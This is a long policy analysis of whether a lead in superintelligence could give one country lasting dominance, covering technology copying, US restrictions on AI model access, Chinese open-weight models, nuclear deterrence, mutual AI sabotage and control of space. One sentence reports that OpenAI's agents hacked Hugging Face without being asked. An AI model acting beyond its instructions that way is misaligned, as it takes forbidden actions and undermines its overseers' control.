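Countries can also learn from products such as chips and robots by buying them and taking them apart. Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to stop another country from getting any at all. But knowing what is inside a machine is not enough to copy it. China has had some of ASML's older chipmaking machines for years and still depends on foreign equipment to make chips.

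To keep other countries from catching up through trade and copying, a government would have to ban many profitable sales that make its own people richer. When an American company sells a robot to a German one, both gain, but other German companies also learn from the robot. This lowers America's future share of the world economy, which the seller has no reason to care about. Davidson thinks Americans would dislike shutting out other democracies to protect that share. He considers it more likely that the United States and its allies would shut out authoritarian countries, as they already do with chips. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try to outgrow everyone else, using obedient AI to run the government and block unwanted sales.

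### The German factory

Even without theft, companies in the leading country would have good reason to build up industry in other countries. Superintelligence would give the United States an enormous supply of mental work, which is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. In Davidson's example of a German factory run by American AI, the robots stay in Germany and build the next generation there, so German industry grows rapidly even though Germany never developed superintelligence.

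If a single American company controlled the AI, it could charge a German factory almost as much as the AI's help was worth. If several companies competed, the factory might keep most of the gain. Kokotajlo doubts that competition would be that strong, because there would be few AI companies and their superintelligences could coordinate on prices. He compares the arrangement to colonialism, in which Europeans built mines, railways and factories on other people's land and kept much of the profit. Davidson calls the analogy chilling, but notes that the German government could tax the factory whoever owned it. Colonial rulers used their power to prevent such taxes, and Germany could collect one only if the United States did not do the same.

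A simple calculation shows how much the location of factories matters. Suppose American AI raises manufacturing tenfold wherever companies can use it, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate for AI that directs human workers, and manufacturing stays the same everywhere else.

| Who can use American AI | US share of manufacturing | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17% | 28% |
| Everyone except China | 23% | 4% |
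| Only the United States | 67% | 11% |

If the United States withheld its AI only from China, China would fall far behind, but three-quarters of the world's manufacturing would be in countries other than these two. To get a majority of world manufacturing, the United States would have to withhold its AI from its friends as well. This calculation exaggerates China's loss, since China has its own AI. China's AI would also make a complete ban costly, because a German factory could switch to a Chinese supplier and American companies would lose most of their foreign income.

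### Would secrets be safer with AI?

Kokotajlo expects copying to become much harder during an intelligence explosion. Secrets now leave companies mostly through people, who change jobs, talk to friends or spy for other governments. Once AI did all the research, no person would know the important secrets, and a human spy could not join an all-AI research team. He thinks a company could stop its AIs from leaking secrets more easily than an industry can stop its people. The leader's better AI would also help it keep hackers out.

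He also thinks copying products would be too slow to matter. If American technology advanced 100 times as fast as normal, engineers abroad would still take months to work out how a new robot was made, and by then it would be obsolete. They might never understand some of the designs.

Davidson objected that the engineers would have AI too. If AI speeds up invention 100-fold, it should speed up copying at least as much, because copiers start with more clues. Kokotajlo agreed this would hold if both sides had equally good AI, but he expects the leader's to be far better. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's research is 100 times as fast as normal, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson granted that Germany might then be too slow to catch up using Chinese AI. It might do better if American companies were still competing to sell it their AI.

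The next table shows how many years of progress, at the normal rate, the leader would make while someone else copied a product.

| Speed of the leader's progress | Copying takes six months | Copying takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times normal | 1 year | 2 months |
| 10 times normal | 5 years | 10 months |
| 100 times normal | 50 years | 8 years |

Copying still works well when progress runs at 1.9 times the normal rate, which is what METR measured for Anthropic's models. At 100 times the normal rate, even a very fast copier would be too far behind to catch up. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strong for the kind of intelligence explosion he expects, but weak for progress close to today's speed.

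Secrecy would also be easier to maintain for AI research than for machines. People would build the first robots under AI direction, and any of the thousands of workers and suppliers who handled the parts could photograph a gearbox. A leader that used factories in other countries would be giving those countries its designs. Robots would have to replace most of these people before the factories became as secure as a laboratory staffed only by AIs.

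People are still heavily involved even in AI research. Foreign-born people make up as much as 70 percent of the technical staff at the leading American AI companies, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Replacing staff with AI would remove the risk that they leak secrets but increase the risk of theft, because one file of model weights would hold much of the knowledge that had been spread among hundreds of people. It is also unclear whether AI would keep secrets reliably, since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without being asked to.

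### When the US government blocked access

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

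The government restricted access to Fable 5 over an apparent security concern, not to win an industrial contest. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials seemed worried about a way around the safeguards that prevent people from using the model for hacking. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review.

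The US government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. These appeared to be US companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The government approved a wider release in July and finished a framework for future models in August, but did not publish the framework. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the result as licensing in all but name. In October it was still unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

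These events show that the government is willing to interrupt a company's business at a few hours' notice when it fears an immediate danger, but not that it would keep the best AI from friendly countries for a year or more to gain a larger share of world industry. The ban lasted 18 days and hurt American customers as much as foreign ones. A lasting ban on foreign customers would need a reliable way to tell them from American ones.

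It would also need a firmer legal basis. Export controls normally cover things that cross a border, but people abroad can use a model while its weights stay on American servers, as Tech Policy Press notes. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that existing law treats such use as an export. The Commerce Department has classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could argue that access amounts to a transfer of technology because rivals can train their models on the answers they get. But under the rules, showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code in the United States is not an export, even though an expert could partly reconstruct the original code from it. At least one company sued over the order. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law.

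In Davidson's example, an order like this would stop American AI from directing the German factory, perhaps in the middle of a shift. It would not take back the robots the factory had already made or what the workers had learned.

### China's free models

The factory could also replace the American AI with a Chinese model. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The day after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as AI without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a response to the order, but Z.ai must have trained the model earlier, so only the timing and marketing can have been a response.

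Some evidence suggests that other countries want AI that Washington cannot switch off. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Rio de Janeiro's city government has published its own model. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of usage in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. The 61 percent figure probably overstates their share of all AI use, because a business that uses only one company's models has little need for OpenRouter.

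The US government can do little about a model that is already public. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, brought back a year of unresolved policy debate in a single news cycle, according to Fedasiuk (2026) in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying. The Treasury secretary said sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad limits on open models, according to Lawfare. Just Security argues that limits on American open models could backfire, because other countries would build on Chinese ones instead.

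Open models still leave other countries behind the leader. A factory could do a great deal with a model like GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind the best American ones, at today's pace of AI progress. But if progress were as fast as in *AI 2027*, an open model six months behind might be useless for copying the leader's machines.

Chinese companies might also stop giving their best models away. A government that expected to win the industrial contest would have little reason to help other countries compete. Even if the companies kept publishing their models, they would depend partly on American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).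 Cutting off that computing could therefore slow the spread of AI to other countries more than another ban on American models would.

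## Whether the leader could settle the matter by force or by control of space

A leader that could not stop its rival from copying might try force. It would have to act before the rival's industry caught up, so it might have only months. Better AI could help almost at once with hacking, planning and intelligence. New weapons take longer to design, test and manufacture, and a rival with nuclear missiles could do terrible damage in the meantime. Control of space might make a lead permanent, but it would probably come too late to decide the first years of an industrial contest.

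### What better software could do at once

A country with superintelligence could use millions of copies of it to hack a rival's computer networks and analyze intercepted messages and satellite pictures, without building any factories. It could also plan operations faster than any human staff. Aschenbrenner's idea that early superintelligence might disable a rival by hacking depends on this early advantage.

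AI also makes it much cheaper to search for breakthroughs. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gives code-breaking as an example. Half a dozen mathematicians might need a year and a million dollars to produce one promising idea. AI agents can generate and test a thousand new methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most will be useless, but each costs less than a dollar, so an AI's idea could be a million times less likely to work than the mathematicians' and still be better value.

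Research by a superintelligence works best when a computer can check the answer, but a new aircraft has to fly before anyone can trust it. Davidson and Hadshar expect some technologies to speed up only after the industrial explosion has begun, because research on them needs physical equipment for experiments. The leader might therefore be far ahead in hacking while its aircraft and missiles were hardly better than before.

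Armed forces are also slow to use the technology they have. *Engines of power* (2023), Ding's paper with Allan Dafoe, argues that technologies such as electricity change warfare through many separate innovations and only after a long delay. In a recent example of such delay, American forces reportedly used a 20-month-old AI model in planning against Iran. Ding and Dafoe think countries with a strong industry in the technology itself gain most. For AI, that industry is chips, models and software, so under their theory the country with more factories would not necessarily gain most.

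Hacking is also a poor way to win permanently, because engineers can repair a network and an attack often reveals the flaw it exploited. A leader that shut down its rival's power grid for a month would need some way to turn that month into a lasting advantage.

### What has to come from factories

Recent wars have used up very large numbers of weapons. Ukraine says it made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, most of them cheap models that fly only once. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched about 800 attack drones and decoys, according to Ukraine's air force. Both sides keep improving their drones' software, but units still need enough drones to benefit from those improvements.

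Defenders can run out of interceptors too. In June 2025 the United States reportedly fired 100 to 150 of its THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, to protect Israel from Iran. It used about a quarter of its stock in twelve days, when American manufacturers were delivering about a dozen a year. At that rate, they would have replaced about eight by the time the next war with Iran began in February 2026.

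Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out a simple rule in 1916 for how quality trades against quantity. If every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon, a side's strength is

effectiveness × number²

A side with half as many weapons as its opponent therefore needs them to be four times as effective to match it. China manufactures 1.6 times as much as the United States. If it also had 1.6 times as many weapons, American weapons would have to be 2.6 times as effective. China installs nine times as many robots as the United States, and if it had that advantage in weapons, American weapons would have to be 81 times as effective.

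Lanchester's rule leaves out many factors, such as surprise and geography, but it shows why a larger force is hard to beat and that quality can still win if the gap is large enough. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq lost about a hundred tanks for every one the coalition lost. Under the rule, a hundredfold advantage in effectiveness would make up for having a tenth as many weapons. Superintelligence might eventually provide such an advantage, but not by updating the software in existing weapons.

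The leader would therefore need its own robot factories, and they would have to multiply quickly. AEI's *What it takes to mobilize for war* notes that mobilisation depends on how fast one side expands relative to the other. With a nine-month head start and industry that doubled every year, the United States would reach 1.7 times its starting output before China began to expand. That would bring it about level with China, which is too little to justify attacking a great power. If industry doubled every month, the same head start would multiply American output by 512, and China's larger starting output would no longer matter.

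### Would twice the output mean a 30-year lead?

The idea from Forethought's podcast that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead may be based on past growth rates. Davidson notes in his Forethought article that countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. At that rate, a country with twice its rival's output would be about where its rival will be in 30 years.

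That reasoning fails for countries today. American output is eight times Britain's, which is three doublings, but Britain is not 90 years behind in technology. The American economy was roughly twice as large as the Soviet one for much of the Cold War, but the Soviet Union kept up in missiles and submarines. National economies differ in size mostly because of population, and countries learn from one another.

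The claim makes more sense for two automated economies that share nothing. Each would get better at making things as it made more, so the one that had doubled its output one more time would also have better technology. Davidson and Hadshar think robot production must double one to five times before costs halve. If it takes three doublings, each makes production about 26 percent more efficient. American productivity has grown by something like 1 percent a year over the long run, so each doubling would equal about 23 years of ordinary progress. The full range of one to five doublings gives 14 to 70 years. A 30-year lead from one extra doubling is therefore believable, at least in manufacturing. It is less clear whether the lead would carry over to weapons, which depend on particular inventions as well as on general efficiency.

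But the lead would not last 30 years. If industry doubled every year, the rival would have the same technology a year later. The leader would have to use its advantage within that year and be sure that 30 years of progress was enough to defeat a nuclear power.

### Why nuclear weapons protect poorer countries

North Korea's case suggests that a country needs more than wealth to disarm a rival. South Korea's economy is about 60 times as large as North Korea's, and the American economy is larger still. Yet nobody has tried to disarm North Korea by force since it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Even before that test, its artillery could have killed a great many people in Seoul, so a country does not always need nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

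Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that coercion and intense competition continue despite nuclear weapons. Sanctions have kept North Korea poor even though it has nuclear weapons. A leader in AI might likewise cut a nuclear-armed rival off from chips and foreign markets, but it could not send soldiers to close the rival's robot factories without risking a nuclear attack on its own cities.

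The most important factor is second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack. Countries protect it by hiding missiles on submarines and moving others around on land. According to Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argue that AI's power to make one country dominant will remain limited as long as its rivals keep this ability.

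To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy or intercept almost every warhead. China has at least 600 nuclear warheads. If a surprise attack by the United States destroyed 99 percent of them, six would be left. If American missile defences then had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, the United States would still have a 47 percent chance of losing at least one city.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the choice as a formula. An attack is worthwhile only if the value of winning is greater than

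V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the attack disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the cost of attacking. If I is small and a government considers nuclear retaliation a hundred times as bad as victory is good, it should attack only if it is more than 99 percent sure of success. No government could rehearse such an attack on the real target, so it is hard to see how one could be that confident.

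*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure other countries about powerful AI, similarly says that a decisive strategic advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level. It says this would take several demanding technical achievements. A country would not automatically gain these by being richer.

### How AI could weaken deterrence

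Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Better intelligence could reveal where a country keeps its warheads, missiles and submarines. Fast autonomous weapons could attack those forces, or the systems leaders use to give orders, before anyone could respond. As war speeds up, leaders would also have less time to notice a false alarm or use a hotline. Even a mistaken belief that an enemy can find one's submarines could be dangerous.

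Nuclear forces would have trouble adapting because countries replace them slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to Generous and colleagues. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If technology advanced ten times as fast as normal, the equivalent of 110 years of ordinary progress would occur between the start of the submarine's construction and its first patrol.

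Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation, which no nuclear power has been able to do for decades. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts more weight on time, arguing that nuclear weapons give a country a chance to develop safer ways of retaliating, but that without AI comparable to the leader's, the country will be too slow and will eventually lose its power anyway.

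Generous and colleagues are more hopeful. They think it is safer to prepare many different means of retaliation than to keep repairing the current ones, because no single breakthrough would defeat them all. They think the United States could probably always keep the ability to retaliate if it innovated constantly, and China might too if its AI was good enough. They admit that this could start a dangerous arms race.

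The size of the lead therefore matters a great deal. If China were nine months behind at the current pace of progress, its AI could find most of the same weaknesses in China's forces, and it would have time to fix some of them. At the faster pace described in *AI 2027*, China might not understand what had gone wrong. Even then, the leader would need large numbers of sensors and interceptors, and China would probably see it building them.

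China could make an attack riskier without matching that effort, by keeping more missiles ready to launch or letting machines decide when to launch them. Rendall and colleagues think automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They concede that AI might make some decisions more rationally than people do. But a country that automated launch decisions out of fear would be risking its own survival and everyone else's on a hastily designed system.

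### Why rivals might act first

A rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to use force while it still could. In a nuclear standoff, waiting is safe as long as each side can retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that waiting is not safe in a race to AGI, because the other side may build it anyway. The damage that deters nuclear war then no longer gives either side a reason to hold back. The paper's model assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely, which overstates the danger of coming second if the loser keeps a second-strike capability. But a government that believed this assumption could act on it even if it were wrong.

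*Demonstrating Restraint* describes a fear of "trampling", in which the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. Promises would do little to reduce this fear. Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race could provoke war depends on the same fear.

The industrial explosion would give a rival even more reason not to wait. A rival might tolerate a leader with better AI and ordinary factories, since it could hope to catch up. But once the leader's robot factories were doubling every few months, the rival would become relatively weaker with each month of delay. The most dangerous time might therefore be early in the industrial explosion, when everyone could see that the leader would pull further ahead but the leader did not yet have the weapons to protect itself.

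### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to manage this danger, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a country that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

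The sabotage would start small, for example with a cyberattack on a data centre, and escalate if the project continued. Physical attacks would be a last resort. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would discuss in advance what they would not tolerate, avoid hardening their data centres against attack, and eventually let the other side inspect them. The main aim would be to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no people involved.

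Wildeford and Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. Everyone knows when a nuclear attack has begun, but AI improves in small steps, so a rival may never find one step that seems worth a war. Spies might also miss a hidden project, or misjudge what a visible one can do.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics that a recursion is a clear enough line, and that deterrence can work without an exact one. For example, American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. A project would also be hard to hide, because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that it would be hard to put them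 underground.

The reply about data centres is better than the one about recursion. AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, and if the human share shrinks gradually, recursion may have no clear starting point. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that recursion could also be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months or years, which would leave time for sabotage if spies noticed it.

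Some objections to MAIM wrongly judge it as a threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja say it works by stopping a project early, not by punishing an attack afterwards. Wildeford and Delaney object that it may be impossible to tell who carried out a cyberattack, and that a country might not be able to retaliate after an AI-enabled attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems matter less for MAIM than they would in a nuclear war. If a company's data centre keeps failing, the company loses time even if it doesn't know who is responsible.

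It is harder to explain why anyone would dare to carry out the threat. In a 2018 policy document, the United States said it might answer a serious cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a greater risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might expect them to. Hendrycks and Khoja think countries would take that risk once they understood that a rival's superintelligence threatened their existence. That may be true, but a China confident in its second strike would feel less threatened and have less reason to risk war, so MAIM is most credible when nuclear deterrence looks weakest.

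Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different problem. A country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or its rivals sabotage it, so if the sabotage might fail, the country may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat of sabotage would still slow the project by forcing the country to spend money on protection, and might steer it towards less dangerous methods. Their reply is a reasonable defence of a more modest scheme, one that delays a race but may not prevent it.

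*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. Uncertainty about what each side can do and will tolerate would make a miscalculation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such dangers exist but blame the race itself. They think that without some agreed scheme, countries would still sabotage one another, with less warning. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

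If China were nine months behind, sabotage that took the United States nine months to repair would erase the American lead, and China would still have the larger industrial base. A stable version of MAIM could also favour China. Binder's calculations suggest that AI no better than people could run an industrial explosion, so if each side stopped the other from going beyond that level, both could still build robot factories, and China would start with more.

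American leaders might then treat a rapidly growing Chinese robot industry as another bid for dominance. Sabotaging that industry would be much harder than sabotaging an AI project, because a country has only a few giant data centres but many factories.

### Could a lead become permanent in space?

In his Forethought article, Davidson describes how a country could make a temporary economic lead permanent by taking control of resources in space. Growth on Earth has limits, and once the leader reached them, other countries would eventually catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the leader used its temporary advantage to take control of the rest, it would have more than 99.9 percent of the solar system's resources, and other countries could never catch up.

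Suppose the United States had 90 percent of world output because its technology was far ahead. Without control of space resources, its share would fall as others learned the same methods. If it claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources before they did, its share would stay high even after everyone had equally good technology.

This argument explains how a country might keep a lead, but not how it would get one. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only 60 percent of space, particularly if the others saw that letting it take everything would leave them unable to resist it. Davidson thinks the leader might persuade them to let it take more by making a binding promise to respect their independence. Arriving first may also bring advantages that turn a small lead into a large one, but he leaves that question open.

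The full benefit of controlling space is also far off. Increasing energy use a billionfold takes about 30 doublings, or 30 years if it doubles every year. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) write that solar panels in some orbits collect five to seven times as much usable energy per square metre as panels on the ground, so a country would start to benefit much sooner. They also expect waste heat to limit industry on Earth eventually. For the next decade or two, however, nearly all factories will be on Earth.

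### American rockets against Chinese factories

The United States is further ahead in rockets than in AI. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (November 2026) considers why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's capacity to launch mass into orbit once its giant Starship rocket is flying.

SpaceX made about 52 percent of the world's orbital launches in 2025, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026). Its share of the mass launched was larger, and Sri (2026) reports that Elon Musk, its chief executive, has said this share could exceed 95 percent once Starship flies often. That forecast depends on a rocket whose first orbital mission SpaceX was planning for late 2026, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's satellite ambitions squeeze out rivals reliant on its rockets*. China is also developing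 large reusable rockets, so even a 99 percent share might not last long.

The American government does not own this capacity either. Reuters expects SpaceX's own satellites and its commitments to NASA to take up most of Starship's launches. CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* warns that relying on a single company weakens the government's bargaining position, and that a disruption to that company's supplies could threaten military capability. A rival would also know which company's launch sites to attack.

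Davidson and Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, asked whether American strength in space could offset a Chinese lead in industry on the ground. They considered how moving into space first could help a country. It could take scarce orbital positions, test more designs and get better at building robots for space. It could also start using material from the Moon or asteroids, which it would not have to launch from Earth.

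These advantages would take years to matter. Suppose the United States has $100 trillion of machines and buildings on Earth and China has $160 trillion, and both double every year. The United States also builds a $1 trillion space industry that doubles every six months. The US total would pass China's after about six years. This assumes that space industry can grow twice as fast, though its first machines would have to work in a vacuum, far from repair facilities. It also assumes that China builds no space industry of its own during those six years.

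### Could the United States keep China out?

Stone and colleagues examined two ways of keeping a rival out of space. In one, which they call soft lock-out, a country occupies the best orbits and the best sites on the Moon. They estimate that this would add $49 billion to $73 billion, or about 5 to 7 percent, to the cost of a rival's $1 trillion space industry. A rival whose economy was doubling every year could make up that difference with about a month's growth.

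Hard lock-out means using force. Satellites carrying interceptors would destroy rockets on their way up from Earth.

| System | Cost to set up | Cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hard lock-out, as Stone and colleagues estimate it | $150 billion to $390 billion | $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion |
| Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence | about $175 billion, by President Trump's May 2025 estimate | about $1.2 trillion |

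The costs are similar because the technology is similar. The most contentious part of Golden Dome, President Trump's signature defence programme, is a set of satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while their engines are still firing, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). A rocket carrying a satellite looks much like a missile at that stage. *Freedom in outer space at risk*, from the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, warns that any state able to intercept launches could decide who gets to use space.

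The same satellites could block both China's space programme and its nuclear missiles, so China would have two reasons to fear them. Parrack and Davidson discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it, though China might act before finding out whether he is right.

A rival could respond in many ways. Parrack and Davidson list jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and attacks on launch sites. Stone and colleagues add that a rival could launch many rockets at once to overwhelm the interceptors, destroy them in orbit, or threaten war on Earth. Their cost estimate covers only today's fixed launch sites, so a rival that built more sites or launched from ships could make the system more expensive. Scattering debris to close off space would not help the leader much either, because Stone and colleagues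 found in earlier work that it would not keep rivals out.

Fighting in space may also be slower than people expect. *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* (Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) argues that a surprise attack would not settle a space war, and that the winner would be the side that could keep replacing its losses. It also argues that the United States has too few suppliers and buys too slowly for a long fight. On September 14, 2026, the American Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, disclosed that the United States had weapons in orbit, but he did not say what kind or how many. Rockets would give the United States an early advantage, but China could offset some of it by producing more satellites and more anti-satellite weapons.

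The United States also has a great deal to lose from a war in space. Novelly (2026), in *Space war looms*, writes that the country is unprepared for such a war, which could disrupt the satellites that support financial transactions, shipping and some of the military's most important missions. SpaceX alone has launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, so a war that made orbit unsafe would hurt the leading country most.

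Stone and colleagues estimate about a 5 percent chance that locking rivals out of space would lead to a decisive strategic advantage. They think it about 85 percent likely that growth in space gives the first country a big lead that a well-funded rival could still recover from. In the remaining 10 percent, the balance of power in space reflects the one on Earth. These figures are judgements, but the low one for outright dominance makes sense because the leader would have to keep its interceptors working for years against a nuclear power trying to destroy them.

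American rockets might be more useful in negotiations. Parrack and Davidson discuss how the prospect of a space race could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China, even if the race never took place. The United States could offer China a guaranteed share of space in exchange for limits on how fast Chinese industry grew. That offer would be most valuable to China before it had large reusable rockets of its own.
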